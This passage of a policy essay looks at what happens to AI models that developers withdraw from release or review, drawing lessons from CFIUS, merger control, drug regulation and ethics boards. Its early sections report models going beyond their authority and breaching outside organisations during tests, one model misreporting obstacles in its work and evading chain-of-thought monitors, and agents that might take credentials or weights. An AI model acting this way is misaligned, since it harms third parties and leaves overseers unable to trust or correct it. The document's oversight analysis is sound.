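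Anthropic's cases are similar, though the public account relies more on the company. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) names the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. These breaches also count as harm, because the models entered the systems of people who had no part in the tests.

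A developer can reduce this danger without changing its release plans. OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable models in September. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that it resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. Cutting off access addresses the risk of an attack during training much more directly than cancelling a launch would.

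Better training may help as well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test and reported the result itself. A score of zero also leaves some doubt. If OpenAI ran the test 100 times, for example, a model with a true failure rate of 3% would have about a one in 20 chance of a perfect score. Within weeks, OpenAI was shelving the next version, partly because it didn't reliably stay within its authority.

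Severity-based review carries its own risk, because finishing a review usually means running the model more, and the July attack happened while OpenAI was running its models in a test. That risk is a good reason to isolate a withdrawn model before anyone continues testing it, and some tests may be too risky to finish at all. But it doesn't justify leaving the model solely to its developer, which may well keep testing it anyway. OpenAI, for instance, planned further research into the causes of GPT-6.1 Astra's problems.

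### Access for selected partners

Anthropic announced its model Mythos on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release because it was so good at cyberattacks. *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (Lee, 2026) describes how the company instead set up Project Glasswing, a $100 million coalition for cyber defence. Anthropic supplied the model to partners so that they could find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploited them. Withholding Mythos greatly reduced the number of people who could use it, but partners outside the company were still using it.

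Lee reports no harm from the partners' use, so this is another case of continued exposure, with an obvious benefit. But the risk from a small group can add up. Suppose 40 organisations have access to the model, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of letting it reach someone who would misuse it. The chance that at least one does within a year is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%. These numbers are also invented, and careful vetting could make the true chance much lower.

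How partners receive a model matters at least as much as how many partners there are. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. LLaMA was much weaker than current models, so the leak did little obvious damage, but Meta could not get the weights back. Partners that use a model only on the developer's servers can't leak it this way.

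### Theft and sale

Specialists treat theft as a serious risk even for unreleased models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) include theft among the dangers that outside auditors should examine, and argue that a model can cause harm even if its developer never makes it available outside the company. This is expert judgement, and no theft of a withdrawn frontier model appears to have become public, though a competent thief would try to keep it secret.

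Theft of a model's weights could do great harm. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The public uses that model behind OpenAI's safeguards, but someone who stole its weights could run it without OpenAI's monitoring and try to train away its refusals. GPT-6.1 Astra was reportedly more capable in several respects, so its weights would presumably be worth stealing too.

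Cancelling a release probably makes theft harder, because a released model has to run on many servers, while a shelved one could stay on a few. But a company might guard an abandoned model less carefully than a product that earns money. An AI agent could also steal the model. In a passage that thezvi quotes, OpenAI warns that research agents may have opportunities to obtain credentials or model weights.

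Sale is the most speculative of the six channels, as there seems to be no public example of a developer selling a frontier model it had withdrawn. The buyer could release the model or keep it under weaker security. A developer short of money might be especially willing to sell a cancelled model, because it earns nothing from customers. If the seller kept a copy, two organisations would have to protect the model instead of one.

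### Training a successor

A frontier model usually begins as a *base model*, which learns general patterns from a huge amount of text and other data. The developer then trains it further, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing tasks well. A developer that cancels the finished model still has the base model and can train it again.

InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says that OpenAI expected to put GPT-6.1 Astra's base through more reinforcement learning and build new GPT-6 models from it. The pause in training OpenAI's most advanced models did not affect GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months after shelving the earlier version. The timing fits the reported plan but doesn't prove that the two models share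 a base.

Reusing a base model isn't necessarily dangerous. If GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to exceed its authority came from the later stages of training, OpenAI could redo those stages and get a better-behaved model. But abilities the base model had already learned, such as knowledge of software flaws, would probably carry over. A reviewer who stopped work on the cancelled model might therefore have to repeat much of that work on the successor.

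According to OpenAI's system card, as thezvi quotes it, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, or whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Leaving out obstacles resembles one of the faults for which OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But the card compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, so these results can't show whether it inherited the fault from GPT-6.1 Astra.

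A withdrawn model can also influence a successor by helping to make it. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model trained with significant supervision from other models. A flawed model in that role could do lasting damage. The GPT-6.2 system card warns that a model could alter test results, generate unsuitable training data or mislead researchers about experiments, and that this might look like ordinary work. Nobody has reported a withdrawn model doing this. If one did, an emergency order under the proposed FRONTIER Act probably wouldn't apply to a successor whose code the withdrawn model had only helped to debug.

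### How much the 2026 cases prove

The attack on Hugging Face and the Anthropic breaches harmed outsiders. The GPT-6.1 Astra and Mythos cases show only that a model can remain in use, or available for further training, after its developer decides not to offer it to the public. None of these cases shows a model causing harm *after* its developer withdrew it. The breaches are relevant because they happened during tests that cancelling a release wouldn't have stopped, but this applies only if the developer keeps running the model.

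The breaches were also much smaller than the disasters that the US bills aim to prevent. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that they caused 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The breaches are good evidence that leading developers can lose control of models under test, but weaker evidence that losing control will lead to catastrophe.

Four cases from two companies can't show how often any of this happens, and most of the details come from the companies themselves. A company that investigates thoroughly and publishes what it finds may look worse than one that does neither. The list is also probably incomplete. Rai reports that an experimental OpenAI model accessed an Australian health system database, and that OpenAI said its review of its models' behaviour could uncover further incidents.

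Outsiders can't easily make a better count, and Kwon and Casper help explain why. They examined four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026: the EU AI Act with its voluntary Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that senators introduced in September 2025. They looked for three problems and found them all in each set, to different degrees. Coverage of internal systems was unclear, assessments didn't keep up as systems changed, and companies could know much more than their regulators. Since the paper is a study of legal texts, it shows what companies might be able to do without breaking the rules, but not how many do it.

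The federal bill has the clearest gap in coverage. It would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, but its ban applies only when a developer provides a system outside its own custody, so a company that broke the bill's rules but released nothing would not violate the ban. The California and New York laws cover internal use. They require large developers to explain how they review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively internally", but they don't define "extensively". If 50 engineers use a shelved model every day, the developer has some room to decide whether that counts.

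Kwon and Casper are more optimistic about the EU Act. Developers who use a model internally normally build it into a larger system with tools and data. They argue that Recital 97 would then treat most such models as placed on the market, even if no customer ever used them.

The second problem is that an internal model can change every day. Kwon and Casper describe a system that its developer assesses in January and then adjusts throughout February. By March its abilities may be quite different, but the developer may have classed each change as too small to report. California might then not learn of the changes until the next quarterly summary.

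The third problem is circular. A regulator needs to know how much computation a company has used, or what its models can do, to tell whether the law covers it. But the regulator often can't demand that information until it knows that the law applies. New York's law partly solves this by requiring large developers to register. The state then knows which companies to watch, but not which models they keep in house.

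Since the paper appeared, Illinois has enacted SB 315. According to Charnock and colleagues, the law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with it. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Those promises are voluntary, but if the companies keep them, outsiders should learn much more about models that are never released to the public.

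### When withdrawal would remove the danger

Withdrawing a model removes most of the danger if nobody can run it any more and no later model has its dangerous abilities. The surest way to prevent anyone from running it is to delete the weights, including all backups, copies held by partners and versions saved during training. If the developer kept the base model and the data from the later training stages, it could recreate the withdrawn model for much less than the original cost. Even after complete deletion, the developer would still know how to train something similar, but it would have to pay for the whole training run again.

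Deletion can make later investigations harder. METR and Redwood Research couldn't question the model behind the Hugging Face attack, and if OpenAI had deleted it, no later investigator could have questioned it either. When a model has caused an incident, it's probably better to seal the weights than delete them. The developer would encrypt the weights, keep them on machines with no network connection and divide the keys among several people, so that no single employee could open them. Sealing leaves a small risk of theft, and outsiders need a way to verify it. The developer also has to stop using the model internally and running routine tests on it, since sealing one copy does little if another is still running.

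Deleting or sealing a model doesn't help much if a successor already has the same abilities. The developer must therefore avoid training new models from the withdrawn model's weights or outputs, or accept a review of any successor it has already trained so. It should also check important research that the withdrawn model carried out or supervised, especially if the model sometimes misreported what it had done, as GPT-6.1 Astra did.

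OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra was incomplete by these standards if, as InfoCity reports, the company planned to build new models from Astra's base. But requiring every developer to delete a cancelled model would be excessive. If a model was dangerous only because the public might misuse it, and it has shown no sign of acting beyond its authority, the developer can remove most of the danger by cancelling the release, keeping the weights secure and not passing them on.

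## Whether companies withdraw to avoid an adverse decision: investment and merger control

The case against letting a developer end its own review depends partly on the assumption that developers are more likely to withdraw when the tests are going badly. Too few AI reviews are public to check this. But officials who review foreign investments and mergers have for decades dealt with companies that withdraw midway, and some publish figures. The rules they apply are all in force, though none requires safety testing of AI models.

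### Leaving a CFIUS review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of government departments, led by the Treasury, that checks whether foreign investments in American businesses threaten national security. Most companies that file do so voluntarily. According to the CFIUS annual report for 2025, filing is mandatory for certain investments in businesses that make or develop critical technologies, and for some investments by buyers in which a foreign government has a substantial interest. These triggers are a little like severity-based review, because they depend on how sensitive the business is and who is investing in it.

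CFIUS can waive the mandatory filing for a buyer backed by a foreign government. The buyer must show that the government doesn't direct its investments and that it has cooperated with CFIUS before. CFIUS granted no such waivers in 2025.

A company can't avoid scrutiny just by not filing. CFIUS can review an unfiled deal, even after it has closed, if a committee member has reason to believe it may raise security concerns. The main attraction of filing is that CFIUS normally can't reopen a deal it has cleared.

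A full filing, or *notice*, begins a review of up to 45 days. CFIUS can then investigate for up to 45 more, and in extraordinary circumstances for another 15. If it still has concerns that no safeguards would resolve, it can refer the deal to the President, who must publicly announce a decision within 15 days. CFIUS itself must generally keep secret even the fact that the companies filed. Companies that expect a refusal therefore have a good reason to withdraw before their case reaches the President.

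Companies need permission from CFIUS to withdraw a notice. The federal regulation 31 CFR 800.509, reproduced in FindLaw's *Withdrawal of notices* (2025), requires them to ask in writing and give their reasons. CFIUS ordinarily agrees, but where appropriate it can track what the companies do before they file again, impose interim protections against the specific dangers it has found so far, and set a date for the new filing. A government department that has filed its own notice about a deal also needs approval from the whole committee to withdraw it.

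Suppose a foreign company is buying an American chip designer. On day 60, CFIUS tells the companies it is worried that engineers abroad would see designs used in military radar, and the companies ask to withdraw. CFIUS could agree, give them 30 days to file again, and require them to keep the designs in the United States until then. The refiled notice would count as a new one, so officials would get another 45 days to review it. Nothing comparable happens when a company withdraws an application for an assessment under the EU AI Act.

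CFIUS's deadlines also stop running during a government shutdown, when its staff can't work. CFIUS reports that funding lapses paused active cases for more than 120 days in total. The proposed American AI Security Act would need a similar rule, or a long shutdown could make the NSA miss its deadline and free a developer to deploy its model.

### What the CFIUS figures show

The figures for 2025 come from CFIUS, and most of those for 2024 from Mondaq's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report*.

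| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Notices filed | 209 | 207 |
| Investigations | 116 | 114 |
| Notices withdrawn | 49 | 61 |
| Withdrawn and refiled | 42 | 51 |
| Withdrawn, and the deal abandoned | 7 | 10 |
| Presidential decisions | 2 | 2 |

These are counts of notices, not deals. If two companies withdraw and refile twice, their single deal appears as three notices and two withdrawals. Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) reports that the share of notices withdrawn and refiled rose from 18% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 25% in 2025, but CFIUS warns that each case depends on its own facts, which makes year-to-year trends hard to interpret.

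Companies mostly withdraw after CFIUS has raised concerns about their deal. Of the 61 withdrawals in 2025, 58 came after CFIUS had opened an investigation. In most instances, CFIUS had already told the companies that their deal posed a national security risk, and they wanted more time to consider the safeguards it was proposing. From 2016 to 2025, companies withdrew 19 notices during the first review and 536 during an investigation. Timing explains part of this gap, since a company has little reason to ask for more time until the deadline is near.

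The record of *declarations*, a shorter kind of filing, supports the same conclusion. CFIUS must respond to a declaration within 30 days, and the worst it can do at that stage is ask for a full notice or start its own review. Companies withdrew 5 of 925 declarations (about 0.5%) between 2018 and 2025, compared with about 25% of full notices over the ten-year period. Declarations probably involve simpler deals on average, so the two groups aren't strictly comparable, but companies seem to stay in a review when it can't end in a refusal.

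However, companies filed again after five in six of their withdrawals in 2025. Those companies mostly wanted more time to negotiate, or had changed their deal enough to need a new notice. A regulator that treated every withdrawal as an attempt to avoid an adverse decision would therefore usually be wrong. An AI developer might have equally good reasons to withdraw a submission, such as to retrain a model after a reviewer found a fault in it.

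The ten abandoned deals are closer to a developer dropping a release. In seven of them, CFIUS either found no safeguards that would resolve the risk or proposed some that the companies wouldn't accept. In the other three, the companies gave up for commercial reasons. Security was therefore the main stated reason, but ten cases are very few, and the two reasons can overlap. For example, a buyer might call its decision commercial because the safeguards would have made the deal unprofitable.

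### Restarting the clock in American mergers

American merger rules make it much easier to withdraw. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act (HSR), companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice and wait before completing it. Torys' *U.S. Federal Trade Commission Codifies Hart-Scott-Rodino Withdrawal and Refiling Procedure* (2013) gives the initial wait as 30 days, or 15 if the buyer offers shareholders cash for their shares. To investigate further, officials issue a *Second Request* for more documents and data, which extends the wait and can be very expensive to answer.

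A buyer can withdraw its premerger filing at any time without permission. According to the FTC's *Tips on Withdrawing and Refiling an HSR Premerger Notification Filing* (2025), it can also refile once without paying a second fee. To do so, it must withdraw before the waiting period ends and before officials issue a Second Request, then refile within two business days without materially changing the deal.

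If a buyer files on day 0, withdraws on day 29 and refiles on day 31, a new 30-day wait begins, and officials have until day 61 to decide whether to issue a Second Request. The buyer accepts a month's delay in the hope that the extra time will satisfy the officials. When the FTC adopted the rule in 2013, it described the procedure as "entirely under the control of HSR filers".

Leaving this control to the buyer is fairly safe because the companies can't merge until the new wait is over, so a delay holds up the buyer without exposing the public to the merger. The same procedure would be riskier for an AI model that the developer could keep using internally. Restarting the clock would then be much less of a burden on the developer, and the reviewers would learn about any danger a month later.

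A buyer can also withdraw after receiving a Second Request. vLex's *Premerger Notification; Reporting and Waiting Period Requirements*, a copy of the FTC's notice of the 2013 rule, explains that withdrawing cancels the filing. It also ends the Second Request, unless the company has already certified that it has substantially complied. A company can therefore escape the most thorough part of the review by calling off the deal. If it later revives the deal, it has to file, pay and wait again.

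A separate part of the rule deals with companies that make inconsistent statements about a deal. If a buyer tells the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors, that its deal is over, the rule automatically treats the merger filing as withdrawn. In an example in LegalFix's *Section 803.12*, a buyer offers to buy a company's shares directly from shareholders, then signs a merger agreement with the company and announces that it is withdrawing the offer. Its filing ends that day, but it can refile within two business days on the basis of the new agreement. Refiling starts a new waiting period.

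This prevents a company from telling investors that a deal has been called off while keeping the filing active. A law on AI review could apply the idea in reverse and treat a developer's public announcement that it has stopped using a model as a formal statement to the reviewer. A developer that made a false announcement would then face the penalties for lying to an official.

The public figures on abandoned American mergers are weaker evidence than those from CFIUS. McDermott's *Antitrust M&A Snapshot* (2024) relays reports that companies had abandoned 37 deals in three years under FTC pressure. That suggests many companies would rather withdraw than fight the FTC, but it doesn't show how many of the deals were unlawful. A lawsuit can last longer than a buyer's financing, so a company might abandon a merger that a court would have allowed.

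### Proving abandonment in the EU

Under the EU's Merger Regulation (Official Journal of the European Union, 2004), companies must notify the European Commission of a merger or takeover above a certain size and may not carry it out until the Commission clears it. If the Commission has serious doubts about the deal, it must open formal proceedings. Article 6(1)(c) requires it to end them with a decision, unless the companies "have demonstrated to the satisfaction of the Commission that they have abandoned" the deal.

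Once proceedings have begun, companies that want to end them by withdrawing have to prove that they have given up the merger itself, not just retracted their paperwork. This protects the Commission against a company that withdraws shortly before a refusal and comes back with the same deal a few months later.

*MCI v Commission*, a case that began under an earlier regulation, showed the limits of the Commission's power. In October 1999 the American telecommunications companies WorldCom and Sprint agreed to merge in a deal initially worth about $127 billion. They notified the Commission in January 2000. The Commission opposed the merger mainly because it thought the combined company would dominate the market for top-level internet connections.

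According to the press release from the Court of First Instance (2004), Mario Monti, the competition commissioner, announced on 26 June 2000 that he would propose prohibiting the merger. The next day the companies wrote to the Commission to withdraw their notification, adding that they no longer proposed to merge in the form they had notified. The Commission prohibited the merger anyway on 28 June, reasoning that the letter didn't formally withdraw the merger agreement the companies had signed (European Commission, *Commission Decision of 28 June 2000*, 2000). On 13 July the companies announced that they had definitively abandoned the merger.

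WorldCom, by then renamed MCI, challenged the prohibition, and the Court annulled it in September 2004. The Court accepted that on 27 June the companies still had some hope of merging in some form. But it held that the Commission's power depended on an actual agreement, not on the companies' hopes. The Commission can't prohibit a merger before the companies have agreed to it, and it loses that power once they abandon the agreement, even if they are still negotiating a different one.

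The Court also found that the Commission had treated the companies unfairly. The Commission had usually closed cases when companies withdrew their notifications, so WorldCom and Sprint were entitled to expect the same. At the very least, officials should have warned them that the letter wasn't enough. This part of the judgment probably matters less today, because the current regulation expressly requires companies to prove they have abandoned the deal.

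WorldCom and Sprint wrote their letter the day after Monti announced a prohibition, which is strong evidence that they withdrew to avoid it. It isn't conclusive, because American officials also opposed the merger and might have stopped it by themselves. Withdrawing did eventually help MCI. *EU Found Wrong to Bar WorldCom Merger* (2004), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, said that the company had no plans to revive the deal, but that the judgment cleared its regulatory record in Europe. The Commission had investigated for more than five months and was left without a valid decision.

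The Court's reasoning would help an AI developer that actually cancelled its release if the law ties review to the release, because the release, like the merger agreement, would no longer exist. It would help little if the law requires review of the model itself.

Merger control also bans companies from merging without clearance, a safeguard that AI review mostly lacks. Companies that falsely claimed to have abandoned a merger and then went ahead would break this ban, and the Commission could order them to undo the merger. A developer that secretly kept using a model it claimed to have shelved would usually break no such ban.

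### Voluntary cessation in American courts

*Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw*, the case about mercury in a river, is a leading example of the *voluntary cessation* doctrine. Under this doctrine, a defendant can't end a case by stopping the disputed conduct unless it shows that the conduct can't reasonably be expected to resume. The Supreme Court applied this test strictly and didn't treat the case as over, even though Laidlaw had come to comply with its permit and reported that it had permanently closed and dismantled the plant. Laidlaw had kept its permit to discharge waste, and the Court left the lower courts to decide whether it might break the rules again. A developer that switched off the servers running a dangerous model but kept a copy of the weights would be in much the same position.

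A defendant can pass the test if it gives up enough. In *Already v. Nike* (2013), Nike had sued a smaller company over the design of a shoe, and the company had countersued to cancel Nike's trademark. Nike then promised, unconditionally and permanently, not to sue over the company's existing designs or close imitations of them. The Supreme Court held that this promise was broad enough to end the dispute.

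The government made a weaker promise in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). It had taken a man off the No Fly List and declared that it wouldn't relist him based on the information it then had. The Court held that this wasn't enough to end his lawsuit, because the government might still relist him if he did the same things again. A developer's statement that it has "no current plans" to release a model is much closer to this declaration than to Nike's promise.

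The doctrine alone can't keep an AI review open. It applies to lawsuits, where someone claims that the defendant has broken the law, but a developer under review may have done nothing illegal. Whether a regulator can continue a review after a withdrawal depends on the law that gives the regulator its powers. Congress could adopt the doctrine's test, however, and require a developer that wants to end a review to show that it couldn't reasonably be expected to use or release the model later.

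### How withdrawals distort the record

Suppose that over several years, reviewers begin testing 20 AI models, of which 5 are dangerous. The developers of 4 of the dangerous models expect bad results and withdraw, which ends those reviews under the rules. The reviewers finish testing the other 16 models and correctly fail the one that is dangerous.

The published record would then show 1 failure in 16 reviews (6.25%), although 5 of the 20 models (25%) were dangerous. The reviewers made no mistakes, but the withdrawals kept four of the five dangerous models out of the record. A legislator who saw only the completed reviews might conclude that dangerous models were rare and that the reviewers needed less money.

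Publishing the number of withdrawals would solve part of the problem. If people knew that reviewers had started 20 reviews and failed 1 model, and that developers had withdrawn 4 others, they could work out that between 1 and 5 of the models (5% to 25%) were dangerous. They still couldn't tell the exact number, because some developers might have withdrawn for lack of money or to fix an unrelated fault. To narrow the range, reviewers would have to record what they had found by the time each developer withdrew.

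Excluding the 51 notices that companies withdrew and refiled, CFIUS had 156 notices in 2025, which is roughly the number of cases that reached a final outcome. The President prohibited two of those deals (1.3%), and companies abandoned another seven over security concerns or safeguards, for a total of nine (5.8%). Counting only the prohibitions would therefore miss more than three-quarters of the deals that failed for security reasons.

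Even the higher figure is uncertain. It could be too high, because the President might have allowed some of the seven, and companies that rejected CFIUS's safeguards might have accepted them if they could not withdraw. It could also be too low, because some buyers probably never propose a deal that they expect CFIUS to oppose, and a count of withdrawals cannot include them. A count of abandoned AI reviews would similarly omit any model that its developer decided not to train.

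CFIUS publishes enough for outsiders to make this correction while keeping the companies' names secret. For American AI testing, there is no public count of the CAISI evaluations that developers cut short, so nobody outside the government can calculate even a range.

### What remains after a company leaves

When companies abandon a merger agreement, the combined company that officials were worried about never comes into existence, so it is reasonable to close most merger reviews once the deal is really over. But a withdrawn AI model still exists and can still do harm.

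Abandoned investments can still pose some danger. In 2025 CFIUS signed agreements with companies in two abandoned deals to address "residual national security concerns". CFIUS doesn't say what these were, but a buyer may, for example, have seen sensitive designs during the negotiations. In five other cases, the Treasury allowed the companies to withdraw only on conditions that lasted until they had finished abandoning the deal. Abandoning a deal can take time, particularly if the buyer already owns part of the business and has to sell that part.

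CFIUS imposed terms in seven of the ten cases in which companies withdrew and abandoned their deals, even though abandoning a deal usually removes most of the risk. The argument for such terms is stronger when a developer withdraws an AI model but keeps the weights, because it could start running the model again within hours.

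## Which duties survive withdrawal in medicines, human research and nuclear power

When a company abandons a drug trial, hospital pharmacies may still hold unused doses, and patients may already have taken the drug. A utility that closes a reactor still has its radioactive fuel. In these fields a danger can remain after the project ends, as it does when an AI developer cancels a launch but keeps the model. American and European rules now in force set out what a company or researcher must still do after withdrawing.

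### Withdrawing an experimental drug

Before testing a new drug on people in the United States, a *sponsor*, usually the company developing it, normally has to send the FDA an investigational new drug application (IND). The sponsor can withdraw the IND at any time "without prejudice", so it may apply again later. But section 312.38 of the FDA's regulations requires a sponsor that withdraws to notify the FDA, end every trial under the IND, tell the doctors running them, and have all stocks of the drug returned or disposed of. If it withdrew for a safety reason, it must also promptly explain that reason to the FDA, the doctors and the ethics boards that oversee the trials.

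Suppose a sponsor is testing a drug at 12 hospitals and withdraws after three patients develop liver damage. All 12 hospitals have to stop the trial and deal with their unused stock, and their ethics boards learn about the liver damage. A board reviewing a similar drug can then look for the same problem. An AI developer under an equivalent rule would have to stop using a withdrawn model, recover its partners' copies, and tell reviewers about any danger that led it to withdraw.

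A trial of fialuridine, a hepatitis B drug, shows that a drug can keep harming patients after they stop taking it. In 1993, when one patient's liver failed in the thirteenth week, researchers at the National Institutes of Health took all 15 patients off the drug. Seven developed severe liver damage, which got worse after they had stopped taking it. Five died and two survived after liver transplants. This was an emergency halt rather than an ordinary withdrawal of an IND, but doctors still needed to know about the continuing danger to look after their patients.

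Under Section 312.38, a sponsor must explain its withdrawal only if it withdrew over safety, so a company that saw worrying results and was also running out of money could call its withdrawal commercial. This weakness is limited because sponsors must separately report serious and unexpected suspected reactions while a trial is under way. If an investigation shows that an earlier event was reportable, the sponsor has at most 15 days to report it. The FDA should therefore have much of the evidence before the sponsor decides to withdraw.

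The FDA can also halt a trial with a *clinical hold*. An IND takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it unless the agency imposes a hold, so a trial can begin without the agency's explicit approval. If a sponsor asks the FDA to lift a hold and responds fully to its concerns, the agency has 30 days to answer, but the hold remains in force even if the agency misses that deadline. The emergency orders proposed in the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, could lapse through official delay. The FDA's rule protects patients better, but it also lets a slow agency delay a harmless trial.

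The FDA can move an IND to *inactive status*, without ending it, if the sponsor enrols nobody for two years or all its trials stay on hold for a year. The sponsor no longer has to send annual reports, but the investigators must be told of the change and any remaining stocks of the drug must be returned or disposed of. To resume trials, the sponsor must submit a new plan and normally wait 30 days. After five inactive years, the FDA can propose to terminate the IND.

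This would suit an AI model that a developer has shelved but may want later. The developer would have little paperwork while the model was out of use, and reviewers would get a month's warning before anyone ran it again. But the arrangement would need a reliable way to show that the model was idle. A hospital can't easily run a drug trial without patients and staff noticing, whereas a few engineers could run a shelved model without anyone outside the company knowing.

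### Publishing what the reviewers found

A company that wants to sell a drug files a separate marketing application. eCFR's *§ 314.65 Withdrawal by the applicant of an unapproved application* lets the company withdraw that application at any time before approval by writing to the FDA. If the agency has found deficiencies, it lists them in the letter acknowledging the withdrawal. This preserves the reviewers' unfinished work, which would help if the company applied again. But the letter goes to the company, so other people may not learn what was wrong.

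The EU makes more of this public. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses many new medicines for the whole EU under *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004* (European Union, 2004). EMA's *Procedural advice on publication of information on withdrawals of applications* explains that, under Article 11, a company that withdraws its application before the agency has given its opinion must tell the agency why. The agency must publish those reasons and its assessment report, if it has one, after removing commercial secrets. The European Parliament (2024) has adopted a position on a new law that would replace the regulation, so the wording may change.

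Article 11 requires the assessment report to be published only "if available", so publication depends on when the company withdraws. An EMA assessment takes up to 210 days, not counting pauses while the company answers questions, and the first reviewers usually report around day 80. If a company withdraws on day 60, there may be no report to publish, but there probably will be one if it waits until day 150 to see the reviewers' questions. Article 11 is therefore much better at exposing a company that leaves because of what reviewers found than one that leaves before they find anything.

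CureVac, a German company, withdrew its first COVID-19 vaccine from EMA review in October 2021, saying it wanted to concentrate on a newer vaccine. The EMA published that reason, but added that questions about the vaccine's quality remained open and that the main trial had shown only modest efficacy. CureVac had already announced the efficacy result, about 48%, but the agency's account was still more informative than the company's stated reason. Article 11 probably didn't apply, because this was a *rolling review*, which comes before a formal application, but the case shows what publication can add. An AI developer might similarly say it was dropping a model to work on a better one, which could be true and still leave out a reviewer's main concern.

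There is good evidence that companies leave important findings out of their own announcements. In a 2015 study in the *BMJ*, Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared 61 letters in which the agency declined to approve a drug with the companies' press releases. The letters contained 687 statements about deficiencies, and the press releases matched only 93 of them (14%). Press releases are short, so that figure alone doesn't prove much. But seven of the letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, and only one press release mentioned this.

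The study covered refusals, and companies may be more or less open when they withdraw. The FDA has begun to publish many of its refusal letters, so companies now have less control over what the public learns. For AI, the study supports having the reviewer publish the findings, with secrets removed, instead of relying on a developer's announcement. Removing the secrets would be harder than for most medicines, because a detailed description of how a model broke into a network could help someone else do the same.

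### When an ethics approval expires

In the United States, an *institutional review board* (IRB) must approve most research on people that the federal government funds or the FDA regulates. The board must review riskier studies again at least once a year. If it doesn't renew its approval by the expiry date, the approval lapses. Under Tufts University's *Expired IRB Approval*, researchers must then stop the study and can't enrol anyone new.

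A study's approval can lapse because the researcher sent in a form late, so a lapse doesn't mean that the board thinks the study is unsafe. Even so, under the University of Louisville's *Continue a Study*, approval ends at 11:59 p.m. on the expiry date, and researchers must then stop both meeting participants and analysing identifiable data. A rule for AI would need to be similarly broad, because a developer could stop its staff from using a model but keep training a successor on the model's outputs.

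The main exception protects people already enrolled in a study. Suppose approval for a cancer trial expires when 40 patients are taking the drug and 10 more are due to start. The 10 can't start, but some of the 40 may continue if stopping would be bad for them. The researcher can't use the exception just to finish collecting data.

Institutions differ over who decides whether this exception applies. Tufts and Louisville leave the decision to the board. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Organization Policy on Expiration of JHM IRB Approval* leaves it to the board or its chair. Older guidance from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) for researchers it funds lets the investigator decide. An investigator may know the patients best and can act quickly, but also wants the study to continue. This conflict of interest would be worse for an AI developer, which could say that its customers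 depended on a model when the company mainly needed the revenue.

A researcher can lose approval for a study even when nobody is at fault. *Effects of Disasters on Human Research Protections Programs Guidance*, from the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), says that a disaster may make it impossible to keep approval from expiring. It suggests that an institution could rely on a review board elsewhere, though that board may not be able to get the records. In the meantime, research that is in enrolled participants' best interest may continue.

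Individual lapses rarely make the news, so the best-known case is a suspension by OHRP. In June 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old volunteer, died after inhaling a chemical in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University. The next month OHRP suspended nearly all federally funded research on people at the university and some affiliated institutions. Participants already enrolled could continue only where that was in their best interests. Hopkins objected that a blanket suspension was unnecessary, with some justification, since most of its studies had nothing to do with Roche's death. OHRP let much of the research restart within days under a plan to correct the problems. The suspension shows that regulators can halt a very large amount of research without automatically ending treatment that participants need.

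Under these ethics rules, research must stop when its review lapses, because the researcher needs current approval and that approval expires if nobody makes a decision. The burden of delay therefore falls on the researcher, whereas the NSA's deadline in the proposed American AI Security Act would put the risk from delay on the public.

What a developer gains by withdrawing from a review depends largely on whether its permission to use the model expires on a set date or lasts until an official ends it. Suppose a law permits internal use of a high-severity model for six months at a time, and a developer's current permission ends on 30 June. If the developer dismisses its reviewer in April, it gains nothing, because without a finished review it must stop using the model on 30 June. If the law instead allows internal use until an official forbids it, dismissing the reviewer may let the developer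 continue indefinitely.

If halting is the default, an understaffed reviewer could shut down a harmless model by failing to act, and a hostile reviewer could do so deliberately. A court could grant a short extension when the reviewer caused the delay. Some users, such as a hospital that uses the model to monitor patients, might also need time to switch to another system. But an exception for users would have to require more than evidence that someone benefits from the model. Doctors can assess the needs of each participant in a clinical trial, whereas almost any user of a popular model could claim to be better off with it.

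Ethics approval also doesn't cover every study. A privately funded study that the FDA doesn't regulate may fall outside the federal rules, so its researchers may have no approval to lose. Similarly, halting by default wouldn't affect an AI model that never needed permission.

### Asking to leave a nuclear licensing case

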